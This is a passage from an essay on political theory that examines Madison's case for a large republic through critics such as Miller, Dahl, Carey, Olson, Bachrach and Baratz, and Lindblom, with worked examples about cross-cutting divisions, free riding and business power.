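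This pattern consists of cross-cutting divisions, which split people differently on different issues, so that opponents on one are allies on another. Divisions reinforce each other when the same people oppose each other on issue after issue. Miller illustrated the difference with two imaginary societies that each vote on two measures, X and Y. Miller (1984), in *[Pluralism and Social Choice]: Erratum* supplied the labels missing from the original figure.

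| Divisions | Support both | Support X only | Support Y only | Oppose both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcing | 55% | 5% | 5% | 35% |
| Cross-cutting | 35% | 25% | 25% | 15% |

In the digitised erratum, the last figure in the first row is 30%, which makes the total only 95%. The intended figure is presumably 35%, which also gives each measure the same support in both societies.

Each measure then has the support of 60% of voters in both societies, so the result of a vote on X or Y wouldn't show which society held it. But where divisions reinforce each other, 55% of the people win on both measures and are a majority by themselves, while 35% lose on both. Where divisions cross-cut, the group that wins on both is only 35% of the people, too few to form a majority without allies. Half the people win one and lose one, and 15% lose on both.

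In his later paper, Miller measured satisfaction by the share of issues on which a person agrees with the majority. The average is 60% in both of these societies, because it doesn't depend on whether the divisions cross-cut, but satisfaction is spread more equally when they do. Inequality, which he measured as the average distance from the mean, is 0.44 in the reinforcing society and 0.28 in the cross-cutting one. The gap grows with the number of issues. With five issues that each split people 60 to 40, 40% of people lose on all five if the divisions are perfectly reinforcing. Only about 1% do if the divisions are perfectly cross-cutting, meaning that a person's view on one issue has no connection with their view on another.

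This adds a requirement to Madison's argument. He counted parties and interests, but a new interest does little to protect a minority if it divides people along the same line as the existing ones. Suppose a country has a northern majority and a southern minority. If each region also has its own church, and the north has manufacturers while the south has planters, the country has more interests, but no southerner has gained a northern ally.

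Cross-cutting divisions also give the losing side a chance to bargain. In Miller's cross-cutting society, the 15% who oppose both measures could defeat them as a package if enough of the 50% who oppose only one joined them. More than 70% of that group (35% of the population) would have to care more about the measure they oppose than about the one they support. No such alliance can succeed in the reinforcing society, because 55% of the people want both measures. Even in the cross-cutting society the threshold is high, and Miller acknowledges that such coalitions can rarely succeed if people are as likely to feel strongly about the issues they win as about the ones they lose.

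### Do losing groups get another chance?

Scholars dispute whether cycles are common enough to protect anyone. Feld and Grofman, in *Partial single peakedness*, note that cyclical majorities seemed commonplace in theory but very rare in observations of many actual decisions. Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, says one reason for the gap is that older estimates assumed every possible ranking of the options was equally common among voters. He argues that this assumption makes cycles as likely as they can be, and that the slightest departure from it makes them less likely as the number of voters grows. People living in the same world tend to have somewhat similar rankings, especially on matters such as peace and prosperity.

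Mackie also argues that Miller can't claim both that any minority might win and that decisions stay near the centre of opinion. If majority rule can lead to any outcome, any minority might win, but decisions would be arbitrary and often extreme, and people would resent that more than they valued the chance of winning. If decisions instead stay near the centre, as Miller thought they often would, a minority with extreme views will almost never win on the issue it lost.

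An interest may join a winning coalition without changing the policy. Mackie imagines five voters whose views are arranged like the five dots on a die. The voter in the centre can form a majority with any two of the other four, and all six possible coalitions would choose the central voter's policy.

Ingham replies that Mackie confuses two kinds of cycle. One is a sequence of events in which a group adopts one policy after another and returns to the first. The other is a pattern of preferences in which, for every possible policy, some majority prefers another. A group can have the second kind without going through the first. In some of the experiments Mackie cites against cycles, the researchers deliberately gave subjects preferences that formed the second kind, so the stable decisions that followed can't show that such patterns are rare.

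This reply is convincing as far as it goes, but while the possibility of a new majority gives a losing group something to bargain with, the group gains nothing if that majority never forms. The strength of Miller's argument probably depends on what is at stake. It is strongest when people are dividing money or other benefits. Even Mackie accepts that theory suggests instability in pure contests over division, although he adds that some legislatures settle them by giving nearly everyone a share. Miller's reasoning could help explain that practice, since members who may be in the minority next year have a reason to prefer a modest share every year. The argument is weaker for a question such as whether a small sect may worship in public, because the sect wants one particular answer and gains little from joining a coalition that gives the opposite one.

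### Defeat must not be permanent

Even where losers come back, cycling does not prevent oppression at any given moment. *On The Centrality of Policy Outcomes in Dynamic Majoritarian Bargaining Games* (Kalandrakis 2001) analyses three legislators who divide a new dollar in every round. A randomly chosen legislator proposes a division, which takes effect if two of the three vote for it. Otherwise, the previous round's division applies again.

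In the equilibrium that Kalandrakis describes, the legislators reach a point at which whoever makes the proposal takes the whole dollar. On average, this takes at most two and a half rounds, whatever the starting division. A legislator who received nothing last time will receive nothing again if the proposal fails, so the proposer can win that legislator's vote without offering any money. Supporting the proposal also leaves another legislator with nothing, and the supporter can buy that legislator's vote cheaply when it is their own turn to propose.

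Over many rounds each legislator gets about a third of the money, because each is equally likely to propose. But in almost every round, two of the three get nothing. This might be tolerable for money, since a good year can follow a bad one, but it would be much worse if the legislators were taking turns imprisoning each other.

The equal averages also depend on equal chances to propose. In the generalised version of the game in *Majority Rule Dynamics with Endogenous Status Quo*, the proposer takes everything in every round after the first two, whatever each member's chance of proposing. A group that could propose only once in twenty rounds would therefore get about a twentieth of the money, even though its vote counted as much as any other.

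Miller's argument therefore holds only if losers keep the power to bargain again. In the division of 100 units, C could recover because it still had a vote to offer. Suppose that A and B, having agreed on 60 and 40, also vote to take away C's vote. Neither of the two remaining voters can then change the division without the other's consent, so the agreement is permanent. B has a motive to do this because, as long as C can vote, C might lure A away and leave B with nothing.

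A group can also lose its bargaining power while keeping its vote. In an assembly of eight, where three groups have 3, 3 and 2 members, a majority is five. Any two groups can form one, so the smallest group is as useful an ally as the others. If the assembly raises the requirement to six votes, perhaps to protect minorities, a proposal needs the support of both larger groups, and their six votes are enough to pass it. The smallest group's votes can then no longer change the result.

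Prejudice can have the same effect. C's offer to B works only if B is willing to deal with C and trusts C to keep its word. If A and B would rather forgo some of the money than be seen as C's partner, C can lose every vote. Madison recognised colour as a division this deep, although the people he had in mind were mostly enslaved and had no votes to trade.

Having more groups may offer some protection here, for a reason different from Madison's. In a society of three groups, A and B can exclude C and have nothing to fear afterward. In a society of twenty, a group that helps take away a rival's vote loses a possible ally and sets a precedent that a later majority might use against it. Its members may decide that everyone's right to vote is worth more to them than what they could take from one group. But they will reason this way only if they think they might be next, and a secure majority facing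 a small, unpopular minority may not think so.

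## What did Dahl find wrong with the reasoning?

The calculations so far assume Madison's premises. Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, asked whether the premises were clear enough to test and whether they were true. In the first chapter of *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (2013; first published in 1956), he rewrote Madison's argument as a series of definitions and hypotheses and examined them one at a time.

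Dahl thought no political writing by an American was more compactly logical than *Federalist 10*, and he conceded that it was a little unfair to treat Madison, a working politician, as a theorist. Where Madison had left something unstated, Dahl added whatever made the argument most coherent. He was therefore partly criticising his own reconstruction, and his critics later objected to one definition in particular.

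### The argument in numbered steps

Dahl's reconstruction begins like this:

- Hypothesis 1: Without external checks, any individual or group will tyrannise over others.
- Definition 1: An external check on someone is a reward or penalty, or the expectation of one, that comes from another source than that person.
- Definition 2: Tyranny is every severe deprivation of a natural right.
- Hypothesis 2: Putting all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands eliminates external checks.
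- Hypothesis 3: Without external checks, a minority will tyrannise over a majority.
- Hypothesis 4: Without external checks, a majority will tyrannise over a minority.
- Definition 3: A republic is a government that derives all its powers, directly or indirectly, from the great body of the people. Its officials serve at pleasure, for a limited period or during good behaviour.
- Hypothesis 5: A republic without tyranny must keep those three powers out of the same hands, and must stop factions from succeeding against the rights of others or the lasting interests of the community.

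Further hypotheses restate Madison's claims about voting, numbers and variety, which explain how a republic can control factions.

The reasoning depends on Hypothesis 1. Dahl found that Madison and his contemporaries supported it with historical examples and a bleak view of human nature. In this view, people pursue their desires as far as they can, and want power both for itself and because so many other satisfactions depend on it. Benjamin Franklin told the Philadelphia convention that the love of power and the love of money strongly influenced human affairs. This support doesn't show that every unchecked group will tyrannise, as Hypothesis 1 claims. But the argument in *Federalist 10* requires only the weaker claim that conscience and prudence fail too often for anyone to rely on them. A few majorities that restrained themselves would therefore refute Hypothesis 1 without refuting Madison's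 case for a large republic.

Hypothesis 2 has a different problem. In *Federalist 47*, Madison wrote that the accumulation of all powers in the same hands "may justly be pronounced the very definition of tyranny". If so, the claim that a republic must divide power to avoid tyranny is true by definition and gives no information about the world. Dahl preferred to treat it as a prediction that undivided power leads to severe deprivations, but that prediction can fail. In Britain, the leaders of the majority party usually run the executive and control most lawmaking, but they expect voters to judge them, and that expectation is an external check under Definition 1.

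### Can anyone recognise tyranny?

Dahl's main complaint was that nobody had specified the natural rights in Definition 2. Madison's contemporaries agreed about these rights only in the abstract, so they could still disagree about particular cases. They also didn't say how far a government could limit a right before the deprivation became severe. An observer therefore can't determine how much tyranny a country has, or whether larger republics have less.

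Dahl supposed that Madison would at least have called it tyranny to limit a person's natural rights without their consent. This doesn't settle much, because it depends on what counts as consent. Every law that limits a dissenter's rights is tyrannical if people have to consent to each law, but no properly passed law is if they consent tacitly by living under majority rule. Madison leaned towards tacit consent in a 1790 letter to Jefferson, which the political scientist Greg Weiner quotes in *James Madison and the Legitimacy of Majority Factions* (2013).

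Dahl made a similar objection to Madison's definition of faction, since no group ever admits to opposing the public good. George Carey replied that Madison believed in objective standards of justice, by which a majority can be factious whatever it thinks of itself. Carey argues that readers who reject such standards never engage with the theory on its own terms. Law & Liberty's *The Basic Decency of Republican Self-Government*, an essay on Carey's work, holds that this reply demolishes Dahl's objection.

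Carey's reply answers only half of Dahl's objection. Carey shows that the word "faction" has a meaning for anyone who believes in objective rights, but such people can still disagree about what the rights are. In the Missouri Compromise of 1820, for example, Congress admitted Missouri as a slave state and banned slavery from most of the remaining western territory. As Weiner tells it, Madison seems to have thought that the ban infringed the property rights of Southerners, who could not take enslaved people there. He also believed that slavery would end sooner if it spread out. By his standard, the Northern majority was behaving like a faction. An abolitionist who believed just as firmly in natural rights would have called the slaveholders the faction.

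The theory is still useful despite Dahl's objection. A researcher can list particular rights, such as the right to worship or to a fair trial, and ask whether large republics violate them less often than small ones. But the answer will depend on which rights are listed, and if they include a right to own people, restricting slavery can count as oppression.

### Too little fear of minorities

Under Definition 2, a group in power is tyrannical if it severely deprives people of their natural rights, whether or not it is a majority. Yet in the convention debates and the *Federalist*, Dahl found acute fear of majorities and little anxiety about minority tyranny. Madison warned the people to direct all their jealousy at the legislature, which he expected the majority to control. He and his co-authors showed no deep distrust of the executive, although they expected it to be the stronghold of the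 wealthy and powerful few, an expectation that Dahl said turned out to be wrong.

Madison feared minorities less than majorities because, under the republican principle, the majority can outvote them. Dahl objected that outvoting a minority only stops it from passing the laws it wants. The minority can still block laws that other people need, or act outside the law. Lynching in the American South involved both. Mobs murdered Black citizens without any statute authorising it, so the majority had no unjust law to vote down. When the House of Representatives passed bills against lynching in 1922 and 1937, Southern senators filibustered until the bills' supporters gave up.

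Dahl noted in a 2005 article that Madison later came to see minorities as the greater threat. But Madison gave them little attention in his theory of 1787, and a constitution that lets a bill fail at many points helps any minority content with existing laws. Dahl thought Madison intended this protection for minorities whose wealth, status and power an unrestrained majority would probably not tolerate forever. In his view, the theory goes about as far towards avoiding majority control as a theory can and still be democratic.

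Carey thought Dahl had mistaken the purpose of these barriers. *In Defense of the Constitution* (1995) argues that Madison was dealing with two separate dangers: majority faction, in which some citizens oppress others, and governmental tyranny, in which rulers use their power arbitrarily against the people who are supposed to control them. *Federalist 10* deals with faction and relies on the variety of interests, while *Federalist 47* to *51* deal mostly with rulers and rely on the separation of powers. In Carey's view, Dahl merged the two problems by replacing Madison's definition of tyranny with his own, and then treated the remedy for bad rulers as if Madison had meant it for majorities.

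The distinction also answers another critic, James MacGregor Burns, who asked why Madison wanted checks and balances if the variety of interests already restrained majorities. Carey replies that legislators are a small group, hardly affected by the obstacles of a large country, so they might take powers that no popular majority had asked for. Madison also opposed letting the public settle disputes between the branches. Legislators outnumbered the members of the other branches and had friends and relations everywhere, so he expected them to dominate any such appeal and become judges of their own conduct.

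Madison does distinguish the two dangers in *Federalist 51*, so Carey's reading of the text is sound. It also helps Carey's case that Madison argued at the convention against giving every state the same number of senators, the feature that most favours minorities. But in *Federalist 63* Madison recommended the Senate as a defence against the people's own "temporary errors and delusion". Carey considers this a bonus, and stresses that Madison expected the Senate only to delay a majority. That expectation matters to Madison's reputation, but an institution he designed to restrain officials can still let a minority block a law for decades.

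### Did Madison think an unjust majority could rightly rule?

Weiner defends Madison differently, arguing that Madison thought even a factious majority was entitled to rule if it persisted. Weiner treats republicanism as a method of making decisions and individual rights as a standard for judging them. On this view, a law can be unjust but still legitimate, because the people it binds have accepted the method. *Federalist 10* explains how to make unjust majorities rare, but it never says that the government may disobey one. Madison considered two alternatives, rule by one person and rule by a few, and expected both to do worse.

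Two later controversies support this reading. After Congress passed a tariff in 1828, some Southerners claimed that a state could nullify a federal law within its borders. Madison rejected the idea. He argued that an outvoted minority could plead its case or seek a constitutional amendment, and if both failed, it had to weigh the oppression against the harm resistance would cause and its chance of success. But he thought the tariff was within Congress's powers, so his view of the policy may have influenced his view of the majority. The Missouri Compromise is a better test because he disliked the policy. He still wrote that, within the Constitution, only "sound arguments and conciliatory expostulations" could control a Congress backed by a majority of its constituents. In his allegory from about 1821, Mary Bull, who stands for the South, reasons with her stronger husband Jonathan and promises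 to accept his choice of head steward, meaning the president.

Weiner has more trouble with the Bill of Rights. When Madison proposed it to Congress in 1789, he said that courts would be an "impenetrable bulwark" against any assumption of power by the legislature or the executive. Weiner takes this to be about officials who abuse the people, not majorities. But majorities mostly act through legislatures, and in the same speech, which Carey quotes, Madison said that a declaration of rights might be "one means to control the majority". Still, Madison expected the declaration to work by winning respect and rousing public opinion, which fits Weiner's account better than a judicial veto would.

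If Weiner is right, Madison was more of a democrat than Dahl thought, but his theory offers minorities less protection. It relies mainly on conditions that keep an unjust majority from forming or lasting. If such a majority does form and persist, its victims can only persuade, leave or rebel. The theory also bases their duty to obey on consent. White Southerners who lost a vote in Congress had taken part in electing it, but the people they enslaved had no part in electing it and were never asked to agree to majority rule.

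### Social checks and shared norms

Dahl's most influential objection was that Madison exaggerated the checks that officials impose on one another and underestimated those that exist in any society with many independent groups. He doubted that constitutional checks would prevent tyranny without these social checks, and that the United States needed all of its constitutional checks where the social ones existed.

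This is plainly an unfair description of *Federalist 10*. Carey points out that the essay relies on the number of interests, their suspicion of one another and the quality of representatives, and that it proposes no constitutional barrier to a majority. Dahl's objection is stronger against the later essays on the separation of powers.

Madison's social checks work because groups with different interests fail to combine. But Dahl thought that agreement, which *Federalist 10* hardly mentions as a restraint, was at least as important. Wikisum's *Dahl*, an anonymous set of student notes, quotes him explaining that American democracy had lasted because most citizens who take part in politics share certain basic values. By the time they argue about a policy, they have already discarded the options that would violate those values, so a majority that could oppress a minority usually doesn't consider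 doing so.

In Madison's terms, such agreement works on the motive, making people unwilling to oppress others even when they would gain by it and could easily organise. It could protect a minority in a small country as well as in a large one, and a country's size does not create it. Enlarging a republic might even make agreement harder, as Brutus feared when he called for citizens to have similar manners and sentiments. If Dahl is right, the safest society would have citizens who want different things but accept the same limits on how to get them.

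Carey concedes more of this than his criticism of Dahl suggests. He thinks Madison must have presumed that presidents, judges and members of Congress would roughly agree on the limits of each branch's powers, and would show enough restraint not to repeatedly push the system close to collapse. Such agreement and restraint are norms. Carey even faults Madison for not urging his readers to adopt the morality his republic required.

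Dahl thought it more plausible that the Constitution had survived because American society was democratic than that the society had stayed democratic because of the Constitution. But in a 1789 speech, Madison hoped that writing rights down would teach people to respect them, which suggests that constitutions also shape norms. The history of one country can't easily separate these explanations, because Americans have had both democratic norms and the Constitution throughout.

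Agreement also protects only the people it covers. If most active citizens believe that some group does not deserve equal rights, they will not debate granting those rights. That consensus gives the majority the common motive to oppress others that Madison hoped variety would prevent. Dahl's explanation therefore depends as much on what people agree about as on how many of them agree.

### Rule by minorities

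Dahl's alternative to Madison starts from a demanding ideal of democracy. Richard Krouse, a political theorist, explains in *Polyarchy & Participation* (1982) that Dahl derived this ideal from popular sovereignty, political equality and majority rule, then specified eight conditions for achieving it fully. Among other things, every member votes, all votes have the same weight, anyone can add an option to the ballot, everyone has the same information, and officials carry out the result. No country meets these conditions, and Dahl doubted that any could. He therefore treated each condition as a scale for measuring real governments, and called those that passed some minimum level "polyarchies". In *On Democracy* (2015), he later described the institutions that large democracies need, including elected officials, free and frequent elections, and freedom of expression.

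In a polyarchy, the majority seldom decides a particular policy. Most people pay little attention to most questions, and an election shows which candidate they prefer without showing what they think about tariffs or canals. But leaders who must win the next election have to satisfy many different groups. Dahl concluded that democracy differs from dictatorship because multiple minorities govern instead of one, not because the majority governs. Competition for office increases the number and variety of these minorities.

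If this is accurate, majority factions are a less common danger than Madison supposed, because majorities rarely govern. But a bargain among minorities, like the coalitions in the previous section, may still harm a group. Dahl claimed only a high probability that "any active and legitimate group" would make itself heard effectively at some stage of a decision, which does not cover every group. When he published the book, officials in much of the South kept most Black citizens from voting, and many white Southerners did not accept their political activity as legitimate. Writers on interest groups took up the separate question of whether competition among groups helps people in that position.

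Critics also objected to Dahl's account of norms, calling it an elite theory of democracy. According to Krouse, Dahl thought that support for democratic rules was strongest among the politically active minority and weakest among citizens who took little part. Citing studies that found poorer Americans more authoritarian and less active, he suggested that if more of them entered politics, agreement on the rules might weaken and polyarchy might decline. Dahl protested that he was describing existing governments and had kept the stronger ideal of democracy as a goal. Krouse doubts that Dahl had kept that goal, because there is little reason to encourage participation if more of it endangers democracy. He adds, however, that Dahl's later work favoured participation much more.

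The early Dahl relied on political activists to restrain the public's worst impulses, much as Madison hoped a few well-chosen representatives would. *Robert Dahl, A Preface to Democratic Theory*, a handbook chapter on the book, finds a deeper similarity. It mainly argues that Dahl kept Madison's aim of preventing anyone from exercising unchecked power, and cared less about giving the people control over decisions. On this reading, they disagreed about the means, with Madison relying on the constitution and Dahl on society. This explains why Dahl could criticise so much of Madison's reasoning and still end with a theory in which many groups restrain each other. But the chapter overstates the difference in means because, as Carey argued, *Federalist 10* also relies on society.

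### An intense minority and an indifferent majority

Dahl also identified a problem that neither Madison nor a simple majority vote can solve, which is how to weigh a strong preference against a mild one. Suppose that 60 people in a village mildly prefer a new road, while the other 40 would lose their homes to it. The road would win a vote 60 to 40, regardless of how much each side cares. Madison would ask whether the road violated anyone's rights. Someone who finds natural rights too vague might ask instead whose preference is stronger, and many people would say the 40 should win.

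No voting rule reliably produces that result. If the village requires 61 votes to build anything, the 40 can save their homes, but another 40 who barely care can also block a hospital that the rest desperately need. Wikisum reports that Dahl considered two American institutions that supposedly protect intense minorities, judicial review and equal state representation in the Senate, and found that neither solved the problem. The Senate gives extra weight to people in small states whether or not they feel strongly. Dahl concluded that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the problem. Asking people how much they care wouldn't help either, since everyone would have a reason to exaggerate.

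The distribution of opinion also matters. Most people will accept a moderate decision if their own views are near the middle. But when two camps of about equal size hold strong and opposite views, any decision leaves about half the country bitterly opposed, and Dahl thought that democracy might not survive this. The American Civil War is an example of such a division.

Vote trading, like the deal between the fishing and ironworking regions, helps minorities with intense preferences more than formal rules can. The 40 villagers could promise 11 of the 60 their votes on another question in return for votes against a road the 11 only mildly want.

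But anything that gives weight to strong preferences also gives weight to unjust ones. Before the Civil War, slaveholders were a minority who cared intensely about keeping slavery, and many white Northerners cared much less about ending it where it already existed. A rule that favoured the more intense side would have favoured the slaveholders, unless it also counted the people they enslaved. The villagers and the slaveholders both feel strongly, and telling them apart requires some account of people's rights, which Dahl had found undefined in Madison's theory.

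## Does competition among groups really spread power?

The political scientists known as pluralists thought competition among groups spread power widely, though not equally. They turned Madison's case for a large republic into a description of how American politics already worked. Dahl concluded in 1956 that many minorities govern a democracy, but this leaves open which minorities they are and how many people belong to none of them.

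### Overlapping and potential groups

Pluralists were partly answering Karl Marx, who expected workers to unite as a class against the owners of property. Manley (1983), in *Neo-Pluralism*, traces their answer to Arthur Bentley, who in 1908 compared American society to a sphere with an unlimited number of planes passing through it. Each plane divides people differently, such as by race, religion or language, and no single plane sorts everyone adequately. Madison did not go this far, since *Federalist 10*, as Manley points out, treats economic groups as subdivisions of a broader division between people with property and people without it.

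In *The Governmental Process* (1951), David Truman argued that overlapping memberships keep groups moderate. Suppose a trade union has both Catholic and Protestant members. Supporting a law against Catholic schools would split the union, so its leaders will probably avoid the subject. Madison expected rival groups to restrain each other, whereas Truman found part of the restraint inside each group. This internal restraint works only where memberships overlap. An all-white union has no Black members to object when it keeps Black workers out of a trade.

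Truman also relied on what he called potential groups, people who share an interest but have not organised, usually because nobody has seriously threatened it. He thought the most important of these interests was a widespread attachment to the "rules of the game", such as civil liberties and fair procedures. Leaders who expect a violation to provoke people into organising will avoid it, so even unorganised people can have influence. Madison's defensive concert then acts as a deterrent, but only if leaders believe that the people they threaten could organise, and in 1951 few Southern politicians had to believe that about their Black constituents.

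### Who prevailed in New Haven?

Dahl tested pluralism in *Who Governs?* (1961), a study of New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people. The sociologist Floyd Hunter had earlier concluded, largely from informed residents' opinions about who was powerful, that a few business leaders dominated Atlanta. Dahl thought that a reputation for power, or the money to buy it, did not show that anyone had used it, so he wanted to see who got their way when people disagreed.

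He chose three areas of policy: party nominations for public office, urban redevelopment and public education. According to *Democracy's Power Structure*, a review of the book, he used interviews and public records to try to identify everyone involved in decisions in these areas from 1955 to 1959. He then traced who proposed each measure, who opposed it and who prevailed.

Different people mostly prevailed in different areas. The main exception was the mayor, who led what Dahl called an "executive-centered" coalition. The mayor and his aides started new programmes and persuaded business, Yale and the public to support them. Business could often block proposals that directly hurt its interests, but seldom made its own. Dahl also compared 231 "social notables", whose families had attended the city's debutante ball, with 238 "economic notables", who ran large firms, directed banks or owned valuable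 property. Only 24 people were on both lists.

Dahl described New Haven as a city of "dispersed inequalities", in which wealth, social standing, knowledge and public office gave advantages to different people, and nobody had all of them. Stone (2009) explains in *Through a Glass Darkly* that Dahl thought modernisation had produced this pattern, as elections and specialised political roles replaced deference to the city's patrician families.

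Most residents took little part in any of this. Krouse describes Dahl's distinction between *homo politicus*, the rare person who enjoys political activity, and *homo civicus*, the ordinary citizen, who prefers private life and acts only when the government threatens some private goal. Dahl's ordinary citizens are therefore much like Truman's potential groups, and politicians who want their votes have to consider what might provoke them to act.

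In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff disputes these findings, using archives and Dahl's interview transcripts. He defines the upper class as the members of three social clubs, roughly 1,350 families. Of 319 local directors and law partners in the city's business network, 56% belonged to at least one of the clubs, as did 24 of the 25 directors of the largest bank. Domhoff's result differs from Dahl's partly because he used a much longer list of notables, and neither overlap shows who prevailed in any decision.

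Domhoff's evidence on redevelopment is more damaging. He found that a Yale trustee had lobbied the federal government for renewal funds and that the Chamber of Commerce had fully supported the programme. A member of the mayor's own redevelopment team had told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing in the city got done without the largest bank's support. The assistant noted that this sounded like Hunter. This was one official's opinion, and the mayor may still have led the programme. But if the mayor and the bank wanted the same thing, neither had to overcome the other, and studying who won disagreements can't show which of them had more power.

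### Who belongs to the groups?

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider accepted that organised groups competed, but thought that most people did not belong to them. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he compared the pluralists' picture of politics to a heaven whose chorus has "a strong upper-class accent". MDWiki's *Elmer Eric Schattschneider* quotes his view that the range of organised groups is "amazingly narrow" and biased towards business throughout. He found that people who take part in interest groups differ from those who don't much more than voters differ from nonvoters. If so, a government that responds to groups will represent the public less well than one that responds to elections.

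Schattschneider also argued that who wins a conflict often depends on whether someone manages to widen it, according to Wikisum's summary, *The semisovereign people*. Suppose a factory owner cuts wages. The owner will probably win if the dispute stays inside the factory, and so has good reason to call it a private matter. The workers have a reason to involve newspapers, voters and eventually the legislature, because people who join later may change the outcome.

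This partly supports Madison, who also thought a group that dominates a small society may lose its advantage in a larger one. But Madison treated the size of the republic as something a constitution could set. In Schattschneider's account, the winning side tries to keep each conflict small, and a large republic may contain thousands of small conflicts that most citizens never hear about.

### Why the few organise and the many do not

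The economist Mancur Olson explained why some interests might be better represented than others even if nobody was silenced. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he disputed an assumption shared by pluralists and Marxists, that people with a common interest will tend to act on it. As Olson (2008) summarises the theory in *collective action*, when a group wins a higher price or a better law, all its members benefit, including those who did nothing to help. A member of a large group therefore has a reason to let others do the work, which economists call free riding.

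Suppose a tariff on sugar would bring the country's sugar producers $10 million and cost a million consumers $12 each, or $12 million in total. A lobbying campaign costs $2 million, and if only one side runs one, that side will win. The result depends on how many people share each interest:

- **Two producers.** Each would gain $5 million, so either would pay for the whole campaign alone.
- **Ten producers.** Each would gain only $1 million, so none would pay alone. But they can split the cost at $200,000 each, and they will notice if one of them refuses to pay.
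- **A million consumers.** A campaign against the tariff would cost them $2 each and save them $12 each. But for a single consumer, giving $2 makes sense only if it raises the chance of defeating the tariff by more than one in six. One contribution in a million does nothing of the kind, so each consumer keeps the money.

The tariff passes even though it costs consumers more than it gives producers, and consumers outnumber even ten producers by 100,000 to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* classifies this as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each consumer does better by not paying toward opposing the tariff, whatever the others do, but when nobody pays, they all do worse than if everyone had.

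Unequal stakes make it easier for a group to act. A producer with 80% of the market would gain $8 million from the tariff, so it would pay for the campaign itself, and its small competitors would benefit for free. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

Some large groups organise anyway, and Olson thought they usually did so with selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person contributes. A union may make membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations have deducted dues from the rebates members receive from affiliated cooperatives and insurance companies. But unemployed people have no workplace to picket and no job that a union could make conditional on membership. Doctors and lawyers generally organised before manual workers did, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. Olson concluded that collective action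 tends to favour people who are already well off.

Olson's theory adds another reason, beyond Madison's, why large numbers of people find it hard to act together. Madison mentioned people who don't know their own strength or don't trust one another, but Olson's consumers could know exactly how many they were, trust each other completely and still do nothing.

But free riding also weakens the republican principle, because a majority that does not act will not outvote a minority faction. It also makes it harder for people to unite in their own defence, since consumers who want to resist the tariff have the same incentive to free ride as consumers who want to rob the producers. Olson recounts a similar observation from Adam Smith, who thought in 1776 that merchants in a town could easily combine to raise prices, while farmers, "dispersed in distant places", could not. In Smith's example, distance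 protects an organised minority from the majority that pays for its privileges, whereas Madison feared that a majority would oppress a minority.

The reversal is only partial. Voting takes much less effort and money than lobbying, and an ambitious politician can campaign against the tariff on consumers' behalf. A large group may also include a few people rich or committed enough to pay for a campaign themselves. More importantly, Olson was describing people who calculate their own gains, while Madison's definition of faction includes passion as well as interest. People march, give money, and in some cases risk their lives for causes in which one person's help makes no measurable difference. Free riding therefore protects well against a majority whose members would each gain $2 from an injustice, but poorly against a majority that hates the victims.

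The theory is also a problem for Truman's idea of potential groups, because leaders have little to fear from people who would all benefit from organising but would each leave it to someone else.

### Issues that never come up

In their 1962 article "Two Faces of Power", the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that Dahl was wrong to start with decisions. A study of decisions covers only the issues that reach one, and a group might use its power to keep an issue from getting that far. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog (2018) retells their example of a university teacher who resolves, alone in his office, to attack a policy at the next faculty meeting, but sits "frozen in silence" when the moment comes. The minutes would show no disagreement, and a researcher who read them might conclude that everyone was content.

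Bachrach and Baratz (1963) defined the idea more carefully in *Decisions and Nondecisions*. "Nondecision-making" occurs when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the means of force stop a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. It differs from a decision to do nothing because nobody with authority ever has to consider the matter. Bachrach and Baratz borrowed Schattschneider's phrase "mobilization of bias" for the values and procedures that produce this result.

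Their main case came from Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of a small town they called Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that few of its leaders were professionals, and that by tradition it settled every question unanimously. That tradition helped to silence a minority, because anyone who raised an unwelcome subject would have broken the town's agreement. This happened even though unanimity looks like the strongest protection a minority could have, since it lets any group block what it dislikes.

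This complicates Dahl's earlier claim that shared values restrain majorities. Citizens who rule out some options before debate begins may rule out oppressive measures, but they may also rule out a minority's request for relief. Bachrach and Baratz mentioned the demands of Black Southerners as an issue that had only recently reached public debate. They expected defenders of the existing order to use its values and procedures against such demands much more deliberately once the issue was public.

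A sceptic can object that nobody can observe an event that didn't happen. Bachrach and Baratz replied that a researcher can observe the grievance, as well as the values and rules that stand in its way. This is a fair answer for Springdale, where particular people had a complaint and a reason for not voicing it, but it is much weaker where nobody reports a grievance. A researcher who treats all silence as evidence of hidden power could find it anywhere, so the method works only when people say they wanted something and explain why they didn't ask for it.

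### The privileged position of business

Charles Lindblom, an economist and political scientist at Yale, worked with Dahl on pluralist theory in the 1950s. By 1976 both had changed their minds about business. In a new introduction to their book *Politics, Economics, and Welfare*, they wrote that accounts of American politics as competition among interest groups were "seriously in error" because they ignored the privileged position of businessmen.

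Lindblom developed this argument in *Politics and Markets* (1977). In a market economy, private firms decide where to build, what to produce and how many people to hire. Voters blame politicians when jobs disappear, but a government can't order a firm to invest, so it has to offer inducements. Officials learn to consider what business needs before anyone lobbies them, an advantage no union or church has. According to a review in The Spectator (1978), Lindblom concluded that business's position defeats the control that markets and elections together promise citizens. *Politics is no Match for Business* applies the idea to the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a large factory.

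Firms compete for customers, and in politics they often want different tariffs, taxes and regulations. But Lindblom thought they were united on certain "grand issues", which they normally kept off the political agenda. These included private enterprise itself, the autonomy of corporations and the distribution of income and wealth.

Olson's theory seems to count against this. Thousands of firms benefit if the government protects private enterprise, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to others. Olson said his reasoning applied to the capitalist class as well as to workers. Historians and political scientists have long disputed whether American corporations do act together (Kaufman, Zacharias and Marcus, *Managers United for Corporate Rivalry*, 2011).

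Lindblom's mechanism, however, mostly doesn't require firms to act together. Suppose a city proposes a heavy tax on profits, and a hundred firms each cancel plans to hire 50 people because expansion no longer pays. The city loses 5,000 expected jobs, and the mayor may well withdraw the tax. No firm needs to contact another, and none can free ride, because each saves its own money by cancelling. In Madison's terms, the firms have a common motive but don't need to act in concert, so distance and distrust wouldn't stop them.

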